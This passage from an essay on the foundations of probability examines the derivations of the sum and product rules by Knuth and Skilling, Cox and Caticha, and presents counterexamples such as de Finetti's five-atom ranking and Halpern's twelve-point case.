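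They were answering a question that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had asked about rankings of events by probability. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) lists his conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive, no event may rank below the impossible event, and the certain event must rank above it. Adding the same event to both sides of a comparison must also leave the comparison unchanged, provided the added event overlaps neither side. This last condition is Knuth and Skilling's order premise applied to events. De Finetti conjectured that every ranking on a finite set that meets these conditions agrees with some probability measure.

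A counterexample needs five atoms. In this one, atoms 1 to 5 have weights 10, 20, 13, 23 and 26, and total weight determines the ranking of the 32 sets of atoms, except where sets tie. There are four ties, not counting those that come from adding the same atoms to both sides of another tie, and the ranking breaks them as follows.

| Ranked lower | Ranked higher | Total weight of each |
|---|---|---|
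| {4} | {1, 3} | 23 |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | 33 |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | 36 |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} | 46 |

The other ties are broken to match. For example, {2, 4} ranks below {1, 2, 3} because {4} ranks below {1, 3}. This gives a complete ranking in which adding the same new atoms to two sets never changes their order. Each set's value is its total weight, plus 0.1 if it is the higher set in a tie. All 32 values are different, so listing the value of the union for each pair of disjoint sets defines a rule ⊕. For instance, 10 ⊕ 13 = 23.1. The rule is associative because either grouping gives the same set.

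No additive values fit this ranking. If some did, then summing the four comparisons in the table would give a smaller total on the left than on the right. But the two totals are equal, because each column contains atoms 1, 3 and 4 twice and atoms 2 and 5 once.

Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* prints the complete ranking, with the labels 2 and 3 exchanged. The weights in the table are not from that paper and serve only to make the ranking easy to check. Maclagan also shows how close the ranking is to being additive. If the first comparison is reversed, so that {1, 3} ranks below {4}, and the other three are kept, then giving atoms 1 to 5 the weights 7, 16, 10, 20 and 22 reproduces the altered ranking exactly.

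This can happen with five atoms but not with fewer. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) cites the 1959 result that every such ranking of fewer than five atoms has additive values. Any such ranking in the tarts problem, which has three atoms, therefore has additive values, but a ranking in a problem with five suspects may not. *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* reports a similar failure of Cox's theorem in finite domains.

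Adding one atom is enough to rule out the five-atom ranking. Suppose the problem also contained an atom 1′ with the same value as atom 1. Joining 1′ to both sides of the first comparison puts {1′, 4} below {1, 1′, 3}. The second comparison, with 1′ in place of 1, puts {2, 3} below {1′, 4}. So {2, 3} ranks below {1, 1′, 3}, and removing atom 3 from both sides leaves {2} below {1, 1′}. In the same way, the third and fourth comparisons put {1, 1′} below {2}. These two results contradict each other, so no extension of the ranking to the larger problem can satisfy all the premises.

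*Scaled Boolean Algebras* turns this observation into a theorem about finite problems. Additive values exist exactly when one can split the atoms finely enough that, whenever x ranks below y, some part of y has the same value as x.

Another condition needs no extra atoms. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) states it as a theorem of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg: a ranking without ties is additive if and only if it contains no list of comparisons like the one in the table, with every atom appearing equally often on both sides. Larger problems require checking longer lists. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) numbers a series of such conditions and proves that, for every m ≥ 6, some ranking of m atoms satisfies condition m − 2 but fails condition m − 1. So no fixed condition in the series is enough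 for problems of every size, and none of the conditions is about regrouping.

### Whether unobservable differences matter

Knuth and Skilling argue that a property nobody could ever detect should not influence the rules of inference. They make this argument against assuming continuity, but it is also an answer to anomalous pairs.

The answer has some force against the arctangent rule. Suppose nobody will ever join more than 1,000 copies of the atom worth 1.5. Then an additive scale that gives 1 to the smaller atom and 1.0005 to the larger one agrees with every comparison anyone will make, because 1,000 copies of the larger atom total 1,000.5, which is less than 1,001. A higher limit only requires a smaller difference between the two values, so no one who uses addition will ever meet a comparison that proves it wrong.

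This shows that addition is always permissible, but not that it is compulsory, which is what Knuth and Skilling claim. They write that, regrading aside, any departure from the standard formulas "must inevitably contradict the elementary symmetries". The arctangent rule departs from the formulas without contradicting any of the symmetries. It is excluded by a decision to disregard differences that no amount of copying can magnify. That decision may well be sensible, but it is a premise and should be listed with the others.

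The answer does not help with the words or the five-atom ranking. The words "ab" and "ba" have the numbers 4 and 5, so a single comparison tells them apart, but every additive rule makes them equal. The five-atom ranking has 32 sets and nothing infinite in it. The weights 10, 20, 13, 23 and 26 never reverse any of its comparisons, so it departs from addition only by breaking ties. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* calls rankings of this kind "almost representable". However, the weights make {1, 3} and {4} equally likely, which contradicts the definite judgement that {1, 3} is more likely.

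The better defence against the five-atom ranking is to require that a rule still work when the problem grows. Adding one atom is enough to show that this ranking fails, and some finite number of copies is enough for any other faulty ranking, so the defence doesn't require an infinite collection. But it does require that the number of copies have no fixed limit, which a participant in the thread on Knuth and Skilling said fits poorly with their commitment to finite systems. Someone with five suspects in mind must also accept that a ranking of those five is faulty because of a sixth possibility that is not in the problem.

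### The shorter list of 2018

The premise about copies in Skilling and Knuth's later version rules out the five-atom ranking. The other premises are closure (joining two objects gives an object), commutativity and associativity. Without another about order, these premises do not force addition, although Skilling and Knuth write that anyone who wants to know whether a quantity must add need only "check the boxes".

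Their own illustration, a shopping basket, supplies a counterexample that they do not consider. A basket can be described by how many items it holds and whether it contains a nut. Joining two baskets adds the numbers of items, and the new basket contains a nut if either of the old ones did. All four conditions hold: the result is always a basket, order does not matter, grouping does not matter, and one, two and three apples all have different descriptions, as do one, two and three nuts.

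Now join an apple to a nut. The description is "two items, contains a nut", which is also the description of two nuts. If joining were addition, then

apple + nut = nut + nut

and subtracting a nut from both sides would make an apple equal to a nut. Their descriptions differ, and Skilling and Knuth require different objects to have different values. Using several numbers for each object does not help, because the subtraction works on each number separately.

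The premise about copies excludes "take the larger" on its own, because two copies of anything would then have the same value as one. It does not exclude "contains a nut", which is "take the larger" applied to a yes-or-no fact, because the item count beside it still distinguishes two copies from one.

Allowing cancellation, which means removing the same object from both sides of an equation, would rule out this example but not a similar one. The second example records whether the number of nuts is odd or even, instead of whether there are any. Cancellation works there, but two nuts and two apples have the same description, "two items, even", so addition would again make a nut equal to an apple. Strict order rules out both examples. If an apple ranks below a nut, then an apple and a nut must rank below two nuts, and so must two apples.

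The claim that each object gets a list of numbers holds for any finite number of kinds of object, given cancellation and a rule that n copies of one object can match n copies of another only if the two objects match. Such lists can represent even the arctangent rule, since the atoms worth 1 and 1.5 become the pairs (1, 0) and (1, 1), and pairs add. But probability needs a single number. To get one, Skilling and Knuth require that some quantity of each object exactly match some quantity of any other. This excludes anomalous pairs. Read strictly, it also excludes the atom worth √5, which Alimov's condition allows.

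## Why independent systems and chained conditions multiply

Once joining is addition, the scale is fixed except for its unit. Pairing independent systems and chaining conditions must use this same scale, so each has to be multiplication, although either could be addition on a scale of its own.

### Pairing unrelated systems

Knuth and Skilling place two conditions on ⊗, the rule for pairing. Pairing with an element of an independent system must leave sums intact:

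(x ⊕ y) ⊗ t = (x ⊗ t) ⊕ (y ⊗ t)

Pairing must also be associative, so that (u ⊗ v) ⊗ w = u ⊗ (v ⊗ w).

If we add values when pairing systems, the result depends on whether we join alternatives before or after pairing them. In the example of suits and musical keys, let club, heart and natural each have the value 1. Joining club and heart first, then pairing them with natural, gives 2 + 1 = 3. Pairing each suit with natural first, then joining the pairs, gives 2 + 2 = 4. Multiplying values when pairing gives 2 in either order. It is harder to show that no other rule works.

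The 2012 proof begins by reusing the theorem about joining. Since pairing is associative, there should be a scale Θ on which it adds, so that Θ(x ⊗ t) = Θ(x) + Θ(t). This time Knuth and Skilling cannot simply switch to the new scale, because joining would stop adding there. Both operations have to add, each on its own scale. Let ξ, η and τ be the positions of x, y and t on the Θ scale, let ζ be the position of x + y, and let Ψ convert positions back to values. Then

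Ψ(ξ + τ) + Ψ(η + τ) = Ψ(ζ + τ)

Pairing with t moves all three points the same distance, τ, along the Θ scale, and the value of the whole must still be the sum of the values of the parts. Knuth and Skilling call this requirement the product equation.

Suppose the two parts are equal, so the whole is worth twice as much as either, and let a be the distance between part and whole on the Θ scale. Pairing can move these two points together anywhere along the scale, and the upper one must always be worth twice the lower. A step of length a therefore doubles the value wherever it starts. Equal distances on a slide rule likewise stand for equal ratios, which is why adding lengths on it multiplies numbers.

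This still leaves room for irregularities within each step. To remove them, Knuth and Skilling choose two unequal parts such that the whole lies a distance b above the larger part and 2b above the smaller. Moving these points along the scale gives a series in which each value is the sum of the two before it, like the Fibonacci numbers, and a step of length b multiplies the value by the golden ratio, about 1.618. No whole number of a-steps ever equals a whole number of b-steps, so going forward by one and back by the other can reach points as close as anyone likes to any place on the scale. The solution is

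Ψ(ξ) = C·e^(Aξ)

where A and C are constants. Θ is then a logarithm, and adding logarithms multiplies the numbers they stand for, so x ⊗ t = xt/C. The constant A cancels.

The constant C depends only on the unit. A heart is 1/4 of the suits and natural is 1/3 of the keys. With C = 1, "heart with natural" has the value 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is correct for one of twelve equal atoms. In percentages, C is 100 and the pair has the value 25 × 33⅓ / 100 = 8⅓. Knuth and Skilling set C to 1, as Knuth had done in 2003 in an argument from distributivity.

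The theorem about the product equation requires only that Ψ be positive. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on Knuth and Skilling said that this was not enough and that Ψ might also need to be monotonic. The commenter was right that the theorem needs another condition, because some functions satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) but have graphs that come arbitrarily close to every point in the plane, and for some of them e^f solves the product equation. The proof excludes such functions by calling unbounded values "unacceptable" and by treating Ψ as nearly constant close to zero. Both steps would be justified if Ψ were increasing, which it is if Θ preserves order. But Θ comes from the theorem about joining, which requires the operation to preserve strict order, and Knuth and Skilling never list that premise for pairing.

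### A rule that ignores the second system

The premise matters because of the rule

x ⊗ t = x

which gives a pair the value of its first member. Both sides of the sum condition come to x + y, and both groupings of u, v and w come to u. So the rule meets both listed conditions, and it isn't multiplication. On this rule "heart with natural" is worth 1/4, the same as "heart", and the twelve atoms of the joint system total 3.

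Requiring strict order in the second system excludes the rule, because x ⊗ t must then be less than x ⊗ s whenever t is less than s, and the rule makes them equal. Knuth and Skilling could reply that they already require valuations to be faithful. In the joint system, "heart with natural" lies below "heart with natural or flat", so a faithful valuation must give it a smaller number. That is a good reply, but the axiom they draw from faithfulness requires only that values be positive, and the rule satisfies it.

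There is another way to repair the argument. Knuth and Skilling require pairing to distribute over joining only in the first system, and say that the same condition for the second system "may well hold but is not needed". If it does hold, the whole proof takes a few lines. Keep t fixed. The value of the pair adds over the parts of x, so doubling x doubles it and taking a third of x divides it by three. Values that are not simple fractions of each other can be trapped between ones that are. So x ⊗ t is x times some number that depends on t. The same reasoning with x fixed shows that the value is also proportional to t. Therefore

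x ⊗ t = kxt

for some constant k, which a choice of unit turns into 1. Skilling and Knuth use this kind of argument in their 2018 paper, where they apply it to chaining.

The short route also avoids the problem of anomalous pairs, which undermined the general theorem about joining, because it does not involve finding a scale on which pairing adds. It is also hard to think of a reason to accept the condition for suits but reject it for keys.

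### What independence presupposes

Writing x ⊗ t assumes that the value of a pair depends only on the values of its two members, which is false for many pairs of systems. Suppose a bowl holds ten apples and ten bananas, and two of the apples and eight of the bananas are spoiled. Apples, bananas and spoiled fruit each make up half of the bowl. But "apple, spoiled" makes up 2/20 of it, and "banana, spoiled" makes up 8/20. No rule can give both answers from the same two inputs, one half and one half, so ⊗ does not exist for this bowl.

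The symmetries of pairing still hold for the bowl of fruit. Pairing kinds of fruit with conditions, and then with shelves in the larder, gives the same possibilities as pairing conditions with shelves first. Likewise, "apple or banana, spoiled" is still "apple, spoiled" joined to "banana, spoiled". These symmetries hold for any lists of possibilities, so we can't use them to tell whether ripeness is related to the kind of fruit.

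The direct-product rule therefore applies only if a single rule gives the values of pairs from the values of their members, in which case that rule is multiplication. Someone still has to find out, by counting fruit or by knowing how fruit spoils, whether such a rule exists in a given case. In his book, Kolmogorov defines independent events as those whose probabilities multiply, and leaves aside which real events are independent. Knuth and Skilling turn the definition into a theorem, which explains why multiplication is the right test, but they don't answer that question either.

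### Chaining nested statements

To describe the bowl, one needs a number that can change with the context, such as the share of spoiled fruit among bananas, 8/10. This is p(x | z), the degree to which z supports x. Knuth and Skilling assume that joining works within each context as it did before, so that for exclusive x and y

p(x or y | z) = p(x | z) + p(y | z)

The remaining question is how the numbers for different contexts are related.

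In a pack of cards, the ace of hearts is 1/13 of the hearts, hearts are 1/2 of the red cards, and red cards are 1/2 of the pack. Combining the first two fractions makes the ace 1/26 of the red cards, and therefore 1/52 of the pack. Combining the last two first makes hearts 1/4 of the pack, and the ace is again 1/13 × 1/4 = 1/52 of the pack. The steps in this chain have a fixed order, since one cannot go from "a heart" to "a red card" before arriving at "a heart", but the numbers can be multiplied in any order.

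The 2012 proof treats chaining like pairing. Associativity is supposed to supply a scale on which chaining adds, the sum rule has already fixed a different scale, and the two lead to the same product equation. With C set to 1, the solution is the chain rule: if x implies y and y implies z, then

p(x | z) = p(x | y) p(y | z)

Alice's share of the whole, 2/6 × 6/9 = 2/9, is an example. Skilling and Knuth also divide the same nine units another way, joining the 4 to the 3 to make a part of 7. In the tarts problem that part is "Alice did not steal the tarts", and each suspect has two routes to the whole:

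| From | Through | Calculation | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Someone stole the tarts | 2/6 × 6/9 | 2/9 |
| Alice | The Knave did not steal the tarts | 2/5 × 5/9 | 2/9 |
| The Knave | Someone stole the tarts | 4/6 × 6/9 | 4/9 |
| The Knave | Alice did not steal the tarts | 4/7 × 7/9 | 4/9 |

Different routes to the same statement agree because the value of the middle statement cancels.

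### Multiplying after rounding

Here too the listed premises leave gaps. They allow p(x | z) to ignore the context z and equal the value of x alone, with x ⊙ t = x as the rule for chaining. Knuth and Skilling exclude this by remarking that the number "should depend on both" the statement and its context, but that requirement still allows other unwanted rules.

Suppose someone measures how strongly z supports x by rounding the value of z down to a power of two, then dividing the value of x by the result. "Someone stole the tarts" is worth 6, which rounds down to 4, and the whole is worth 9, which rounds down to 8. The context "someone" then supports Alice to degree 2/4, or 0.5. The whole supports "someone" to degree 6/8, or 0.75, and Alice to degree 2/8, or 0.25. The first two degrees can be chained to give the third by rounding the second down to a power of two and then multiplying. Here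 0.75 rounds down to 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, whereas ordinary multiplication would give 0.375.

This rule is associative, its numbers add within each context, and they depend on both the statement and the context. The only condition it fails is strict order. Raising the second number from 0.6 to 0.75 doesn't change the result, because both round down to 0.5. Knuth and Skilling mention "order along the chain" when they invoke their theorem, but the only axiom they list for chaining is associativity.

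The 2018 version has the same gap. Skilling and Knuth write p(x | z) as the value of x times a factor f that depends on z, and conclude that the chaining rule must be proportional to each of its two inputs. If f is the same for every context, the equation implies nothing about the second input, so "ignore the context" satisfies it. The rounding rule also satisfies the equation, since its f is one divided by the rounded value of z.

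What is odd about the rounding rule is how it treats certainty. Given that someone stole the tarts, "someone stole the tarts" gets 6/4, or 1.5. Given only that one of the three possibilities holds, the statement that one of them holds gets 9/8. If certainty has to have the same value in every context, the chain rule follows without strict order or even associativity. Fix y and z, and let x vary within y. The two numbers p(x | y) and p(x | z) both add over the parts of x, and the chaining rule makes the second depend only on the first, so they are proportional:

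p(x | z) = k p(x | y)

When x is y itself, p(y | y) is 1, so k is p(y | z), which gives the chain rule. Knuth and Skilling instead derive the value 1 for certainty from the chain rule. Like the argument for the sum rule, the argument here needs many equal parts, because a few atoms of unequal value do not give enough equations to force proportionality.

The short proof relies most on the assumption that the support for a long step depends only on the support for the two short ones. Together with the sum rule, this means that a change of context never alters the proportions among the remaining possibilities. For example, the ratio of Alice to the Knave is 2 to 4 whether or not "no one" is still possible. Skilling and Knuth defend the corresponding premise in their version on practical grounds, arguing that scientists have to be able to "carve out pieces of the Universe for local investigation",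 even though complete isolation may never be achievable.

The premise holds as long as the context includes everything relevant that the person has learned. For example, news of the theft can change the odds between the suspects if it comes from a guard who watches only the Knave. The person has then learned both that someone stole the tarts and that the guard reported it. Including the report in the context requires a larger set of possibilities, and within that set the proportions hold again.

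### From nested statements to Bayes' theorem

So far x has had to imply y. To deal with statements that merely overlap, Knuth and Skilling turn them into a chain. For any a, b and c, the statement "a and b and c" implies "b and c", which implies c. Once b and c are both known, "a and b and c" says no more than a does. The chain rule therefore gives

P(a and b | c) = P(a | b and c) P(b | c)

This is the general product rule. In the tarts problem, let a be "someone stole the tarts" and b be "the Knave did not steal them". Then P(b) is 5/9 and P(a given b) is 2/5, so the probability that both hold is 5/9 × 2/5 = 2/9. This equals the probability that Alice is guilty, which is the only case where both are true.

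*Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* (2014) derives the product rule directly from "and". The support that c gives to "a and b" could depend on four numbers: the support for a, for b, for a given b, and for b given a. The derivation narrows these to two, the support for a and the support for b given a, and then requires the rule for "and" to be compatible with the sum rule for "or". A derivation from chaining doesn't need the narrowing step, because a two-step chain supplies only two numbers. Cox also started from "and" in 1946, but without a sum rule to fix the scale.

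"a and b" is the same statement as "b and a", so the product rule can be written in two ways. Setting them equal and dividing by P(b) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(a | b) = P(b | a) P(a) / P(b)

All of these probabilities can share a further context c. Suppose someone finds crumbs in the corridor. Crumbs would be there with probability 1/2 if Alice took the tarts, 3/4 if the Knave did, and 1/3 if no one did, since the palace is not very clean.

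| Possibility | Before the crumbs | Chance of crumbs | Both | After the crumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| The Knave | 4/9 | 3/4 | 3/9 | 3/5 |
| No one | 3/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/5 |

The "Both" column adds up to 5/9, the overall probability of crumbs, and dividing each entry by 5/9 gives the last column. Statisticians call the starting probability the prior, the chance of the evidence the likelihood, and the result the posterior. Knuth and Skilling point out that all three are the same function, p, applied to different pairs of statements.

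The direct-product rule could not have done this, because it assumes independence. If the crumbs and the culprit were independent, the chance of crumbs would be the same in all three rows, and finding them would leave each suspect's probability unchanged. The chain rule covers independence as a special case. If learning t leaves the probability of x unchanged, then P(x given t) = P(x), and the product rule becomes P(x and t) = P(x) P(t).

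Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that someone can hold at the same time. Conditioning means adopting P(a given b) as one's new probability for a after learning b. Knuth and Skilling build this step into the meaning of their symbols. They define the context as current knowledge, which excludes everything outside it, so the context changes when the knowledge grows. In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) see it as an advantage of their own theory that it derives conditioning from a consistency axiom instead of postulating it. Their theory requires an inference method to give the same answer however a problem is presented. They judge the lattice approach "correct in spirit" but consider it "a conceptual programme rather than a proved theorem". The second judgement is a little harsh for the product rule, since one extra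 premise completes the proof, but it is fairer for the general theorem about joining.

### Probability as a share

The chain rule makes every probability a ratio. Let m be the value of a statement on the additive scale, before any context has come in. Proportions among the parts of a context do not change, so p(x | t) must be m(x) times a factor that depends only on t. The factor must be 1/m(t), because t has probability 1 given itself. If x extends beyond t, only the part inside t counts. So

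P(x | t) = m(x and t) / m(t)

With a total of 9, the crumbs and the Knave's guilt together have a value of 3 and the crumbs have a value of 5, so the ratio is again 3/5. Multiplying every value by ten doesn't change this ratio.

Knuth and Skilling conclude that probability is "nothing more than the elementary calculus of proportions of measure". The range from 0 to 1, the sum rule and the product rule all follow from writing probability as a ratio of measures. Kolmogorov used the same ratio to define conditional probability, whereas Knuth and Skilling derive it as a theorem. Whether this makes probability itself a kind of proportion is a separate question about interpretation.

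The formula requires a context with a nonzero value. Kolmogorov had to state that condition, but strictly faithful valuations guarantee it for every context except the absurdity, because they give every atom a positive value. Anyone who wants to give a possibility probability zero must therefore remove it from the list or relax the strict inequality. Knuth and Skilling allow zero values as an "elementary generalization", but the ratio is then undefined for any context with value zero, and their formula excludes only the absurdity as a context.

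### Investment returns and travel times

Product rules can hold for quantities that have nothing to do with inference. *The Generalized Product Rule*, a post on LessWrong, considers a company that invests in a faster internet connection and then in a new computer. The return on the computer may depend on the connection. The post makes three assumptions. The total return depends only on the return from the connection and the return that the computer adds given the connection. Raising either of these, with the other unchanged, raises the total. With a third project, such as new software, it makes no difference whether one groups the first two projects together or the last two. The post concludes that, after some change of scale w,

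w(total return) = w(return on the connection) × w(return on the computer, given the connection)

For example, suppose the connection raises the company's value by 10% and the computer then raises it by another 20%. The scale w turns these returns into growth factors of 1.1 and 1.2, and 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32, a total return of 32%. If buying the computer first would have led to the same final value, a counterpart of Bayes' theorem also holds. If the computer alone would have raised the value by 15%, then the connection, given the computer, must multiply it by 1.32/1.15, a return of about 14.8%.

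In the post's travel example, the time needed to visit two cities is the time for the first plus the extra time for the second. Nothing in the example corresponds to "or", so no sum rule has fixed the scale, and "multiply" means no more than "add". The times become factors that multiply only if each is replaced by its exponential. For example, three hours and five hours become 2³ and 2⁵, whose product is 2⁸. The post acknowledges this choice when it notes that addition is a transformed version of multiplication. But its claim that every increasing, associative rule has this form is too strong. The arctangent rule is a counterexample, as it is to Knuth and Skilling's theorem about joining.

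Taking logarithms of probabilities would also turn the product rule into addition, but the values for exclusive alternatives would then no longer add. For example, each face of a fair die has a log probability of −log 6, but the log probability of rolling either of two faces is −log 3, not the sum −2 log 6. Investment returns do not have to satisfy a second rule like this, so they cannot show why conditional probabilities have to multiply on the same scale on which exclusive alternatives add.

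## Cox's earlier route through "and" and "not"

Like the example of investment returns, Cox's 1946 derivation began with a rule for chaining but no sum rule to fix its scale. Cox used negation to fix the scale. Boolean algebra supplies the equations, but solving them requires further assumptions, and most of the later debate is about those assumptions.

### A product from "and"

Let (A | C) be the plausibility of A given C, a number that is higher the more credible A is. Cox assumed that one rule, F, gives the plausibility of "A and B" from two other plausibilities:

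(A and B | C) = F((A | B and C), (B | C))

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who made Cox's theorem central to his textbook on probability, defended this choice of inputs. Someone checking whether A and B are both true can look at B first. If B is false, they can't both be true, so the plausibility of A given B matters only if B is true.

The separate plausibilities of A and B are not enough to determine the plausibility of "A and B". On one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" are equally plausible, so a rule that used only those values would give "heads and heads" the same plausibility as "heads and tails". Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, counted nine possible sets of inputs and ruled out five. The remaining four all include Cox's two inputs. Van Horn chose Cox's version because it is the simplest, but conceded that no argument compels the choice.

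The equation for F comes from grouping three statements in two ways. Suppose someone draws three cards from a pack. Let z be the plausibility that the first is an ace, y that the second is an ace given that the first was, and x that the third is an ace given that the first two were. The plausibility of three aces must not depend on the grouping, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Ordinary probabilities satisfy this. Combining the first two draws first gives 1/25 × 1/221, and combining the last two first gives 1/425 × 1/13. Both equal 1/5525.

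If F is continuous and strictly increasing, Aczél's theorem provides a scale w on which F is multiplication:

w(A and B | C) = w(A | B and C) × w(B | C)

Cox assumed that F has continuous second derivatives, which is stronger than continuity. Continuity alone excludes the arctangent rule, the counterexample to Knuth and Skilling's theorem, because that rule has jumps. For example, joining 0.5 to a value just below 1 gives a result just below 1, but joining 0.5 to 1 gives 1.5.

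F must also be strictly increasing. A finite example that Dubois and Prade published in 1990 shows why this matters. In it, "and" takes the smaller of its two inputs and "not" is 1 − x, and no change of scale turns it into probability. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) relaxes Cox's axioms so that F only has to be continuous and never decrease. It concludes that the axioms then also allow possibility theory, a rival calculus in which "A or B" gets the larger of the values of A and B. This conclusion conflicts with the paper's own axiom for "not". Since "A or not A" is certain, either A or "not A" must have the value 1. The axiom then gives the other the value 0, so no proposition can be uncertain.

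On the scale w, certainty has the value 1, because adding a truism to B does not change the value of B. Impossibility has the value 0. If its value were 0.25, two unrelated statements with values of 0.4 each would have a value of 0.16 together, making them less plausible than an impossibility.

### A sum from "not"

Cox next assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, through a rule S. Negating a statement twice gives the original statement, so S(S(x)) = x. Many rules satisfy this equation, including 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x).

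Consistency with "and" narrows the choice. In the tarts problem, let x be the value of "Alice stole the tarts" and y the value of "someone stole the tarts". There are two ways to calculate the value of "the Knave stole them":

- Start with "someone did", which has the value y. In that context Alice has the value x/y, so "not Alice" has the value S(x/y), and the Knave gets y S(x/y).
- Start with "not Alice", which has the value S(x). In that context "no one did" has the value S(y)/S(x). Denying it leaves only the Knave, who gets S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

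The results must agree:

y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x))

With x = 2/9, y = 6/9 and S(x) = 1 − x, both calculations give 4/9. With (1 − x)/(1 + x), the first gives 0.333 and the second 0.332, so that rule fails. The continuous, strictly decreasing rules that satisfy both equations for all values have the form

xᵐ + S(x)ᵐ = 1

where m is some positive number. If m is 2, for example, a statement worth 0.6 has a negation worth 0.8, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Replacing every value w by wᵐ removes the power. The product rule survives the change, because the power of a product is the product of the powers. Van Horn picks the power that gives 1/2 to any statement exactly as plausible as its negation. On the new scale, P(not A) = 1 − P(A).

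The rule for "or" comes last. "A or B" is the denial of "neither A nor B", so its probability is 1 − P(not A and not B). For "Alice or the Knave" this is 1 − 7/9 × 3/7 = 6/9 = 2/9 + 4/9. *Generalized probabilities in statistical theories* (2014) identifies double negation and De Morgan's law ("not (A and B)" means "not A or not B") as the two laws of logic Cox used here.

### Caticha's version with "and" and "or"

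The philosopher of science John Norton doubted that anyone would find Cox's assumptions obvious without already having probability in mind. He called the rule for negation "alien and arbitrary" and suspected that F appeals mainly to people who expect the product rule. In *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009), Caticha responded by replacing the axioms.

Caticha's derivation has no rule for negation. It starts with "or" for exclusive statements and uses regrouping to show that plausibilities add on some scale. It then eliminates possible inputs for "and" until only Cox's two remain. For example, suppose A is "it is big" and B is "it is big and green". A rule that used only the plausibility of A, with and without B assumed, would not depend on how plausible "green" is. Distributing "and" over "or" then gives the product rule, as in the short proof for pairing.

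| | Cox | Caticha | Knuth and Skilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | Product rule, from regrouping "and" | Sum rule, from regrouping "or" | Sum rule, from regrouping "or" |
| Second result | Sum rule, from "not" | Product rule, from distributing "and" over "or" | Product rule, from regrouping chains |
| Assumes a rule for "not" | Yes | No | No |
| Assumes smoothness | Yes | Yes | No |

Caticha fairly presents this as a partial answer to Norton. If "or" has a strictly increasing rule, negation has a rule too, because "A or not A" is certain, and once A has a value, only one value for "not A" can bring the total up to certainty. Someone who finds the rule for negation arbitrary should therefore have the same doubt about the rule for "or".

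### Halpern's twelve points

Cox's argument has a gap at the equation for F. Regrouping three statements proves the equation only for the plausibilities those statements have, but Aczél's theorem requires it to hold for every x, y and z in an interval. A finite problem has only finitely many combinations of plausibilities. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, based on a 1996 conference paper) gives a finite example where this gap makes Cox's theorem fail.

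The case has twelve points in four groups of three. The plausibility of one set of points given another is usually its share of the weight, as in the tarts problem. The one exception is that whenever the context contains all of the fourth group, a tiny amount of weight, δ, moves from that group's first point to its second.

| Weights (in a different unit for each group) | First point, given the first two | First two, given all three | First point, given all three |
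|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must turn the two middle entries into the last one. Take the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Combining the last two gives 5/19 by the second row, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 by the fourth. Combining the first two gives 3/11 by the first row, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 by the third. The two results differ, so F is not associative. Multiplication is associative and regrading preserves associativity, so no regrading can turn these plausibilities into probabilities.

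But the plausibilities never contradict each other. The clash would appear only in a chain with consecutive steps of 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and no such chain exists among the twelve points. The plausibilities also meet nearly every other condition anyone had proposed. They lie between 0 and 1, they add for exclusive events, and "not" turns x into 1 − x. F is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for inputs above 0, and the order of its inputs doesn't matter. Halpern chose δ small enough to preserve every strict comparison between the original probabilities, so the plausibilities depart from probability only by breaking ties, as in the five-atom ranking.

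The example also shows why the short proof of the chain rule needs many equal parts. Here the sum rule holds in every context and certainty is always 1, but the first two points of the fourth group are in the ratio 3 to 2 when they are the whole context and 3 − δ to 2 + δ in a larger context. Halpern found the same gap in a proof published by Hans Reichenbach in 1949, which assumed the sum rule.

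The mathematician Jeff Paris had closed the gap in 1994 by adding a density condition. For any three numbers from 0 to 1 and any margin of error, there must be a chain of four nested events where the plausibilities of each smaller event given the next larger one match the three numbers within that margin. The equation for F then holds at values arbitrarily close to any x, y and z, and continuity extends it to all of them. But only an infinite collection of events can satisfy this condition.

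Summaries of Cox's theorem often omit this assumption. *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), a draft chapter of Jaynes's textbook, starts from three requirements: plausibilities are real numbers, they agree qualitatively with common sense, and they are consistent. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* gives a similar list of Cox's assumptions, but with classical logic in place of common sense. Halpern's twelve-point example satisfies every assumption on that list, so those assumptions cannot be enough to prove the theorem.

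### How much of the theorem survives

*Cox's Theorem Revisited* (Halpern, 1999) corrected the earlier paper's claim that Cox had overlooked the gap. Cox had noticed that F must be associative for all values, and he explicitly assumed this in 1946. Halpern thought the assumption made the theorem less persuasive. If F is associative and smooth, it is already multiplication on some scale, whatever anyone believes, so the assumption contains much of the conclusion.

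Halpern then set out several ways to repair the theorem:

- Assume that the equations for F and S hold for all numbers from 0 to 1, including numbers that are not the plausibility of anything. This works for finite problems. But Halpern saw no natural reason to accept the long equation for S at values that never occur, and found that hardly anyone except Paris had even mentioned it.
- Extend the problem with irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, until the density condition holds. The person must then have plausibilities for events that were never of interest.
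- Require the same F and S in every problem. Each problem can be finite, but there must be infinitely many of them.

As Halpern understood them, all these repairs rule out a notion of belief with only finitely many grades. In the earlier paper, Halpern called the requirement of one rule for all problems perhaps the most reasonable.

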